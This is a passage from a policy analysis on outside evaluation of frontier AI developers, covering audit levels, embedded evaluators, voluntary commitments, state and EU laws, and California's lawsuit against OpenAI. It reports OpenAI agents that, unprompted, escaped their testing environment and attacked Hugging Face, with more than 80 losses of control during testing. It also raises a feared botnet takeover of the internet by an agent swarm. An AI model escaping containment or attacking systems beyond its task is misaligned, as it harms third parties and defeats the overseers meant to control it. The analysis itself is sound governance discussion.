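| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler errors and some deception | Not yet |
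| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of systems, hardware and governance | That the company is not deceiving the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for any developer whose models are no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as the near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. They count METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. These levels would help anyone drafting a commitment, because a promise to obtain a level 2 audit would be much harder to satisfy with little effort than a promise to obtain "external testing", which could mean a week with a chatbot.

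The proposal calls for periodic audits, extra ones after major changes such as a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring in between, so an audit would not necessarily come before a particular decision. It also relies heavily on incentives. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests consumer products, shows that companies will pay for certification if buyers avoid uncertified goods, and the hope is that insurers and government purchasers will create similar demand for AI audits. If that worked, developers might not need to bind themselves at all. But buyers mostly care about the products they can buy, so their demand might do little to get models audited that a company keeps for internal use.

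### Outside evaluators as the first step in slowing down

Amodei's case for embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) starts from the speed of AI progress. He argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also points to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, though nobody had asked them to. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

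From this he concludes that developers must slow the growth in capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. Even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, he argues, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. But a slowdown requires coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, and coordination requires a way to check that everyone is complying. Embedded evaluators are therefore the first of his three steps, and he calls them key to verifying any promise to slow down.

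The evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. They would have desks, access badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of internal risk teams, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. He argued that laws take time, so companies should also work out standards voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, but in November thezvi judged in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's first agreements fell short of that promise.

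Amodei's case for evaluators is stronger than his timetable. Even if dangerous swarms are five years away, rivals that agree to be careful will need some way to check on each other. The harder problem is that they would learn nothing about Chinese companies by checking American ones. Amodei opposes a slowdown that would let China catch up, and wants tighter export controls on advanced chips to preserve the American lead.

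Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a US Federal Reserve governor, cites research finding that banks under closer oversight are safer than their peers and just as profitable. But bank supervisors have statutory duties and can call on enforcement powers, while an embedded evaluator has only workplace access and a contract. The comparison therefore supports the access Amodei proposes, but also suggests that access may achieve much less without authority behind it.

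### Whether advice without a veto only lends credibility

A developer that can ignore outside advice might still benefit from asking for it, because it can announce that respected experts examined the model, and many readers will assume that the experts approved of it. Consultation could then make the public less cautious without making the model safer. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their task as far more modest.

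Supporters can reply that a published disagreement hurts the company, because staff, customers and insurers will learn that it went ahead against advice. A favorable audit might help a company show in court that it took reasonable care, so an unfavorable one could presumably help the other side.

This reply is convincing only if the evaluator can publish. Amodei promised that evaluators could do so without editorial control by Anthropic. But as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it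 was not seeking approval over whole reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, signed in November, shows how a contract can protect some of this freedom. thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. Readers could then at least see that something was missing, and a company would find it harder to use Apollo's name as an endorsement. A developer that promises to consult outsiders but doesn't give them the right to publish gains credibility without risking embarrassment.

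## The case for keeping outside input optional

OpenAI and Anthropic both praise outside review but decline to require it in most cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls outside assessments a protection against blind spots and describes several kinds the company has arranged since GPT-4, but does not promise future assessments.

The developers have only partly explained this reluctance. They have said that the methods and organisations for outside review are immature, that slowing down alone would help their rivals, and that deep access to a model needs strict security. Other reasons are mostly inferred from how they write their policies: that a duty to seek outside input could delay safety fixes or blur responsibility, that vague wording is safer for a company than a promise it might break, and that an outside body might be slow, captured or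 political.

### An immature science

A developer that binds itself to a procedure has to guess whether that procedure will still make sense when it has to be followed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations prompted models as a chatbot user would. Such tests tell you little about an agent that works for hours with access to other software. Suppose a company had promised in 2023 that outsiders would put 500 dangerous questions to every new model. In 2026, evaluators would still be spending their limited time on those questions, and the company could truthfully say it had kept its promise.

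Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) argue in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that regulating a poorly understood innovation process may stifle it and reduce its benefits, even if the regulation is well intended. Anthropic gives a more practical reason: there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing a company's risk reports, so it treats external review as an experiment.

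But a duty to consult does not have to fix the method. A developer can promise an evaluator a specific type and length of access before a specific decision, and let the evaluator choose the tests. The 500 questions are a bad promise because they specify the tests rather than the access.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to address through the wording of a commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, reply that a commitment to work with such reviewers would help to create them by credibly signalling demand. The shortage also seems less severe than it was when Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and according to thezvi, Apollo alone is sending a team of six for four months. Developers therefore no longer have a good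 reason to keep outside input optional on the grounds that nobody does this kind of review yet, although the agreements don't show that there are enough reviewers for the whole industry.

### Karnofsky's argument for commitments that change

Holden Karnofsky makes the most carefully considered version of the argument from immaturity in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), which he wrote as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had worked with METR in 2023 on the original idea of safety frameworks. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

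He begins with industries that manage risk well. Nuclear regulators can quantify the danger because they study only accidents that damage the reactor core. Drug regulators rely on trials that measure effects chosen in advance. AI developers have nothing comparable. To manage the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a developer would want to know how much AI can speed up each step of the work, for which weapons and which kinds of people. It would also need a way to tell which models can do this and which safeguards would stop them. The worry is mostly about future models, so there are no past cases to count, and good evidence may arrive only once the dangerous model exists.

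Karnofsky argues that mature risk management for AI could take decades to develop, as it did in other industries. He thinks the possible length of the wait makes it less appealing to delay AI development until then, as some people propose, or to delay regulation, as others do. He argues that companies should instead develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its flaws and revising it.

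The early version Karnofsky had in mind was the if-then commitment, which he had described three months before in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. Such commitments would be vague and poorly justified at first, but Karnofsky asked critics to worry less about that and more about how often companies revised them and whether the companies ever settled the questions they had listed as open.

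He thought legislators could not easily work this way, because every change to a law is a new political battle and taking powers back from an agency is hard. Even so, his options for governments included laws that require companies to publish risk practices with certain broad qualities, "such as requirements for third-party audits", and leave the details to them.

The 2024 argument supports making a rough commitment early and revising it in public, rather than keeping consultation optional. It counts against a law or promise that prescribes how outsiders must test a model, but it is compatible with a rule requiring outside testing.

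Karnofsky has since become more wary of commitments. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which gives his own views, he wrote that binding commitments are "harder to get right than I'd thought". He credits the old policy with one partial success. Anthropic made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, partly because staff in many departments knew the leadership had publicly declared this goal. The later goals seemed out of reach to him. Anthropic would probably have had to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years, or pause.

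If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its staff to work under that pressure.

A burdensome duty gives the developer a motive to deny that the condition for it has been met, which is a serious objection to a duty to pause. A duty to consult is much easier to obey, so the motive should be much weaker, and the motive matters less if someone other than the developer judges whether the condition has been met. Karnofsky's experience may even be a reason for more outside input, since he describes a company that had to assess its own models when one answer would have been ruinous.

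He gives separate reasons for not requiring external review sooner. Reviewers see highly sensitive information and gain the credibility to comment on it in public, and the company can't easily rebut unreasonable comments without revealing the details. Anthropic also wants reviewers without even apparent conflicts of interest. They are hard to find because many of its employees share social circles with potential reviewers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that employ them. If Anthropic committed too early, it might find no suitable reviewer. A commitment that applies later still gives it a reason to practise external review now.

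Karnofsky concedes that the threshold for compulsory review "would ideally be somewhat lower/earlier" and that it is set where it is partly because of a lack of time. A fallback could address the fear that no reviewer will be found. For example, if nobody who meets the published criteria accepts within 30 days, the developer would publish the names of those it asked and go ahead without a review.

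In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that a company hasn't committed to pause under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky replied that he had first pushed for the new version in February 2025 and that getting it adopted took a lot of time and effort. That is a fair description of this change, but Anthropic has made smaller ones much faster. A company could learn from experience without escaping its promises if it delayed the effect of any weakening, so that the old terms still covered every model already in training.

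### Rivals and urgent fixes

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge to pause was that careless developers would overtake it. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Under a clause in its Preparedness Framework quoted by AiNews, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first rigorously confirm that this had happened.

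These are arguments against one developer slowing down alone, and consultation doesn't have to slow a developer down by much. Anthropic seems to draw this distinction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the company's share prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators now but postponing the rest of its chief executive's plan for a slower pace until the whole industry takes part. thezvi also reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't get its AI to build better AI. A company that believes this is unlikely to have invited evaluators in if it expected them to make it lose.

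Delay could also do harm by holding back safety fixes. The developers don't quite make this argument, but it follows from OpenAI's statement in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that testing has to keep up. If its staff discovered that a released model gives dangerous help when asked in a certain way, and every update needed a three-week outside review, the faulty model would stay in use for three more weeks.

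A deadline and an emergency exception would answer most of this. The evaluator might get ten working days, after which the developer could proceed even without a report. If a model is already causing harm, the developer could release a repair at once and have it reviewed afterwards. But a developer could use up most of the ten days by providing a broken login, so the period should start only once the evaluator has working access. It could also call a new product a repair, so the exception should cover only changes that add no new capabilities. The developer should also tell the evaluator within a day or two each time it uses the exception.

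A ten-day delay can still hurt a developer in a close race. Developers could shorten the delay by letting outsiders test an early version while their own staff are still testing it, as OpenAI has done before several launches.

### Secrets, expertise and responsibility

Outside testers sometimes need access that would be valuable to a thief. OpenAI has given some of them "helpful-only" models, which answer any request however harmful, and has let others read a model's private reasoning. It requires strict security for this access. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them.

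Someone could argue that secrecy rules out a duty to consult, though OpenAI doesn't draw that conclusion. Every additional person with access is another target for criminals or a foreign intelligence service, and a developer can't recall a stolen copy of a model. A discretionary clause lets a developer refuse to consult when the risk of theft seems greater than the value of another opinion.

The security objection is a strong reason not to hand over model weights, but a fairly weak one against most other kinds of access. Evaluators can usually test a model on the developer's own computers without holding a copy. Anthropic commits to sharing its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, so showing them to a few vetted reviewers would add little to the risk of a leak unless outsiders leak far more often than staff, which is an empirical question. A duty to accept outside input could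 also let the developer reject a particular person on security grounds, provided it then accepted somebody else.

Developers also understand their systems better than outsiders do. For example, before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it retrained the model for biology and hacking to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to do this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

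Over several weeks the reviewers recommended changes, some of which altered the final procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. The reviewers improved an experiment they could not have run themselves. That is a reason to match the kind of outside input to the problem, and a commitment can allow for this by offering a review of methods where independent testing is impractical.

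The developer's superior knowledge also leads to the argument, again mostly inferred, that somebody should be answerable for the decision. If a company must consult, its executives may treat the consultation as permission, and when something goes wrong they can point to an expert who will not pay for the damage. At OpenAI the leadership decides, so it is at least clear who is responsible.

This argument is stronger against requiring outside approval than against requiring consultation, because a developer that only has to listen keeps the final say and the responsibility. A commitment could make it harder for the developer to hide behind the experts by requiring it to answer each recommendation in writing, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

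### Why vague wording pays

A company that breaks a specific promise usually gets more criticism than one that never made it. Avoiding that criticism could be a reason developers write "may". This is an inference, because no developer is likely to say so, but Anthropic's experience makes it plausible.

Public commitments can expose a developer to criticism it would have avoided by promising nothing. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards for more dangerous models, by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not publicly defined the fourth in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current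 policy did define the capability thresholds for the fourth level.

The reaction to version 3.0 was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable. Other companies can presumably also conclude that they should start with less ambitious policies.

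Williams and Freund conclude that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave a promise on paper that it won't follow. This is right, but it doesn't favour saying that a company "may" consult outsiders over saying that it "will". The promises that got Anthropic into trouble depended on solving hard technical problems or on what its competitors did. Whether an evaluator gets ten days of access depends almost entirely on the developer. A duty to consult should therefore be one of the safer promises for a company that is afraid of breaking its word.

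Companies now get written about when they say they "will" do something and fall short, but mostly escape attention when they say only that they "may" do it. Critics could improve this incentive by also counting the promises that companies decline to make.

### Slow, captured or political bodies

The outside party may have its own faults. A government office may take months to hire the specialists it needs. An evaluator may be lenient with the developers that pay it, and Karnofsky has a similar worry about donations from Anthropic's staff. Officials may use a safety review to reward a friendly company or punish a hostile one.

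Developers have shown their concern about politics mainly through lobbying. OpenAI has objected to requiring government approval for access to models, and the US government's order concerning Anthropic's Fable 5 model has given developers a concrete case to worry about. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin complained that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would set an "enormously high bar" before the executive branch could block a model's development or deployment. That bar may well reflect both self-interest and a reasonable precaution against officials who abuse the power.

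All three faults are much more dangerous in a body with a veto. A slow evaluator holds up a release if its approval is required, but if it only has until a deadline to comment, it just misses its chance. A biased evaluator without a veto can still publish an unfair report, but the developer can ignore it, with some damage to its reputation. A list of several qualified evaluators would reduce the danger further, because no single body would control access to the market, as long as someone other than the developer draws up the list or assigns the evaluator from it.

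### An invented example with ten releases

Even a well-designed duty to consult outsiders costs money, and a developer might reasonably object to paying for consultation that finds nothing. The following example is invented and uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A developer plans ten releases. Eight have a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw and two have a 10% chance. A flaw does $1 billion of harm. The developer bears $200 million of that through lawsuits and lost customers, and other people bear the rest. Consulting outsiders costs $20 million per release and catches half of the flaws, which the developer then fixes at no further cost.

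Realistically, the developer bears only part of the harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic has warned investors of lawsuits over harm from its models and of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No lawsuit could make a company pay in full for catastrophic or existential harm.

Consultation avoids an expected $5 million of harm for a safe release (1% × ½ × $1,000 million) and $50 million for a risky one. So from society's point of view, spending $20 million on consultation is worthwhile only for the risky releases.

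The developer counts only the fifth of the harm that it bears itself. Consultation saves it $1 million on a safe release and $10 million on a risky one. Both are less than the $20 million that consultation costs, so a developer that is free to choose never consults, even if it is neither reckless nor dishonest.

| Rule | Consultations | Cost | Harm avoided | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
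| Developer chooses | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Duty on every release | 10 | $200 million | $140 million | −$60 million |
| Duty on the two risky releases | 2 | $40 million | $100 million | +$60 million |
| Duty on two releases picked at random | 2 | $40 million | $28 million | −$12 million |

The $140 million in the second row is eight safe releases at $5 million each plus two risky ones at $50 million each. The defenders of discretion are right here that a duty on every release is worse than no duty, but a duty on only the two risky releases is better than either. Under that rule, the developer pays $40 million and saves itself $20 million, for a net loss of $20 million, while everyone else gains $80 million. The developer would therefore not adopt the rule voluntarily unless it cared about the others or expected some reward.

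The result then depends on whether the trigger can pick out the risky releases. If it does no better than chance, outside review avoids an average of $14 million of harm per release reviewed. That is $6 million less than each consultation costs, so discretion is again the better policy.

An imperfect trigger can still be worthwhile, though. Each consultation gains $30 million on a risky release and loses $15 million on a safe one. A trigger that catches both risky releases therefore comes out $15 million ahead if it also flags three safe ones by mistake, and breaks even if it flags four.

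The developer should not decide whether the trigger applies. Consultation on a risky release costs it $20 million and saves it only $10 million, so it gains $10 million by classing the release as safe. A trigger that outsiders can check, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a model's score on an agreed test, would remove much of this temptation. But a test score is useful only if the test measures something important, so an immature science of evaluation also makes test-based triggers worse.

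The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. If consultation cost less than $14 million, even a duty on every release would be better than none. Such a duty would also be better than none at the original price if a flaw did $2,000 million of harm, because the harm avoided would double to $280 million against a cost of $200 million. People who expect catastrophes from frontier models will assume far greater harm than that, and so will find it worth consulting on nearly everything.

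Where no reliable trigger exists, a cheap initial check might serve instead. Suppose outsiders could reliably identify risky releases for $2 million per release checked. Checking ten releases would cost $20 million, and full consultation on the two risky ones would gain $60 million, leaving society $40 million better off than under discretion.

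## The case for settling the matter by law

Supporters of legislation think that company policy is the wrong way to secure outside input, because a company can rewrite even a firmly worded policy when consultation becomes burdensome. Legislators can change a law too, but they have to do it in public, and a chief executive can't make them do it in the week before a launch.

A law would also bind rivals. In the invented example of ten releases, a developer that was free to choose never asked for an outside review. A law can change developers' incentives by fining those that skip the review and by imposing the same delay on their competitors, so that a company no longer falls behind by consulting.

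The laws passed so far do much less than this. California and New York require developers to report to the authorities, and Illinois also requires them to let an auditor check their conduct. None of the three states' laws on frontier models requires a developer to consult an outsider before it trains, uses or releases a model. The European Union comes closest to requiring that.

### Reports and audits in three states

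California's SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It has been in force since January 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their safety frameworks must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved. These requirements are close to the Seoul commitment to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part, and a company that involved no outsiders could comply by saying so.

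New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows much the same template. These state laws also require large developers to send officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents (DLA Piper, 2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Much of the act resembles the other two laws. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments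 of such risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

The new element is an annual audit, starting on 1 January 2028, for developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the developer hires the auditor, that neither may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. It says the audits examine the risks of models and the measures against them. DLA Piper quotes narrower wording, which calls for "an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the act on safety frameworks.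 The auditor describes how far the developer complied and makes recommendations.

If the narrower reading is right, the audit will mostly test whether a company followed its own framework. OpenAI says only that it "may" consult external experts, so an auditor who found that it never had would have no breach to report, though a good one might recommend a firmer clause. An annual audit can also come long after the decision it reviews. If a developer released a model in January and was audited in November, the audit could improve only later releases.

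California has also considered rules on who may audit AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers with a certificate some protection in court. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Both bills address weaknesses in the market for evaluators, but as introduced, neither required developers to hire one.

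### The European exception

The EU's AI Act requires companies that put the most capable general-purpose models on the European market to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would. The act allows companies to do this themselves, but the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 provides for outside evaluators. Companies can sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the act.

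Signatories to the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. This forms part of a risk assessment that they must complete before they put the model on the market. They can skip the outside evaluators in two cases:

- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The company has looked for qualified evaluators early on, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

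A company that relies on either exception must justify doing so in a report to the EU's AI Office. This is considerably better than OpenAI's "when available and feasible", because someone outside the company can check the justification. The second exception also addresses Anthropic's concern that it might commit to a review and then find no suitable reviewer.

Even so, the Code does not create a general legal duty to consult. A company can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, and show that it complies with the act in some other way. A signatory still decides whether to release a model, subject to the Commission's powers to enforce the act. The Code applies to models placed on the European market, so it covers decisions about training and internal use less directly.

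| Law | Main companies covered | What it requires on outside input | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Under the Code, independent evaluation before release, with two exceptions | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure of how the company uses third parties | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
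| New York RAISE Act | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure, much as in California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure and an annual audit | January 2027, audits January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out. A member of the public who thinks a developer has skipped an audit can complain but can't sue under the act.

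Whether a law would change what developers do depends partly on the size of the fines. Suppose a state required consultation and enforced this with its present fines. In the invented example, the developer was $10 million better off by skipping the review of a risky release. If it counted only money, a fine of $1 million, or even $3 million, would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. Treating a euro as a dollar, that company would expect to lose money by skipping the review if the chance of paying the full fine were greater than one in sixty. Real companies also fear bad publicity and court orders, so small fines still have some effect. But a state would probably need larger fines to change a close decision about a valuable release.

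### What Congress has before it

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and duties would vary by the size of the developer. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

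The bill's main idea is for the government to license competing outside verification organisations. The government could revoke a licence if an organisation's work didn't hold up in practice. Developers and verifiers would answer to the same public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This description comes from Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification and campaigns for it, so its criticism of the bill is more informative than its praise. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

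On 7 October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework that came closer to requiring developers to consult outsiders before a decision. Independent auditors would verify that developers met federal safeguards before releasing covered models, and developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed. If a failed audit blocked the release, the requirement would amount to outside approval.

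None of this binds anyone yet. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders in September for a vote on their own AI bill. But senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

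### The White House Accord

The Trump administration preferred an agreement with the companies. On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

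The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring their models, having an internal team check the monitoring, bringing in an outsider, and giving a board committee oversight of the whole arrangement. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* describes the outsider as "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

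This improves in one respect on the 2023 commitments, which promised outside testing only for major public releases. The new auditor checks controls that apply during training as well as deployment. But the company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls were working as intended. The clause also sets no date for the assessment and gives the auditor no right to publish it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a common way of testing.

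The accord has no legal force. Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president favoured working with AI companies over regulating them. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. But the accord could take effect at once, 15 months before the first audit duties in Illinois. Until then, its value depends on whether the companies are willing to hire demanding auditors when nobody can make them.

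### California's suit against OpenAI

California has meanwhile tried to hold a developer to its public statements under laws that weren't written for AI. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law.

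According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these allegations. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

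If the state wins on this point, a developer's public promise will have more legal weight than it appears to have. A company that falsely told customers it always consulted independent evaluators might face a similar claim, even where no AI statute required the consultation. But this would also give company lawyers another reason to write that the company "may" consult evaluators, rather than that it will. A statute avoids this problem because the duty no longer depends on what the company chose to promise.

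The dispute over evidence also bears on what legal powers can achieve. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. The office says OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. But the state learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these were cases the company reported, rather than 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

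California is asking for penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations quite differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The more important remedy is probably an order to change how OpenAI works. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. But even a complete victory would come long after the attack, whereas a duty to consult is supposed to work beforehand.

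### Whether legislation can keep up

Critics of legislation say that it takes too long, and California's experience offers some support for this. A 2024 bill there, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and set up a working group. Illinois's audits will start two years later than California's would have.

However, a law can pass quickly when politicians agree. SB 315 had been idle for about a year when its sponsor filed the first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Most of the delay is in the start date, and MultiState gives a good reason for it. The field needs time to build the auditing expertise the law will require. Legislators could shorten the wait by starting with a simpler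 duty, such as giving an outside evaluator ten days with a model before release, which needs far less preparation than an audit of a whole company.

A harder problem is that a developer has little reason to obey the laws of a state or country where it neither operates nor sells. The EU regulates whatever foreign companies put on its market, but a Chinese developer could still train a dangerous model and use it in China. A legal requirement to consult outsiders therefore removes the competitive disadvantage of doing so only among the companies it covers. That may be enough to deal with the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, which are subject to the same American rules.

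Within the United States, the dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should set the rule. The Trump administration opposes state laws on AI developers. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed the FCC's move towards overriding such laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Developers have a fair complaint about having to satisfy several states at once, but it is weaker than it sounds so far, because Illinois's law closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

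A national law could also make weak standards permanent. If Congress required only an annual compliance check and barred states from asking for more, states could no longer require developers to consult outsiders before release. Once companies had built their procedures around the weaker rule, they would have a reason to defend it.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that a law can set the standard and leave the methods to licensed verifiers, who can change their tests as the science improves. This meets the objection that statutes lock in bad tests, but verifiers who compete for developers' business may try to win it by being lenient. The power to revoke licences would help only if officials noticed poor work before it led to an accident.

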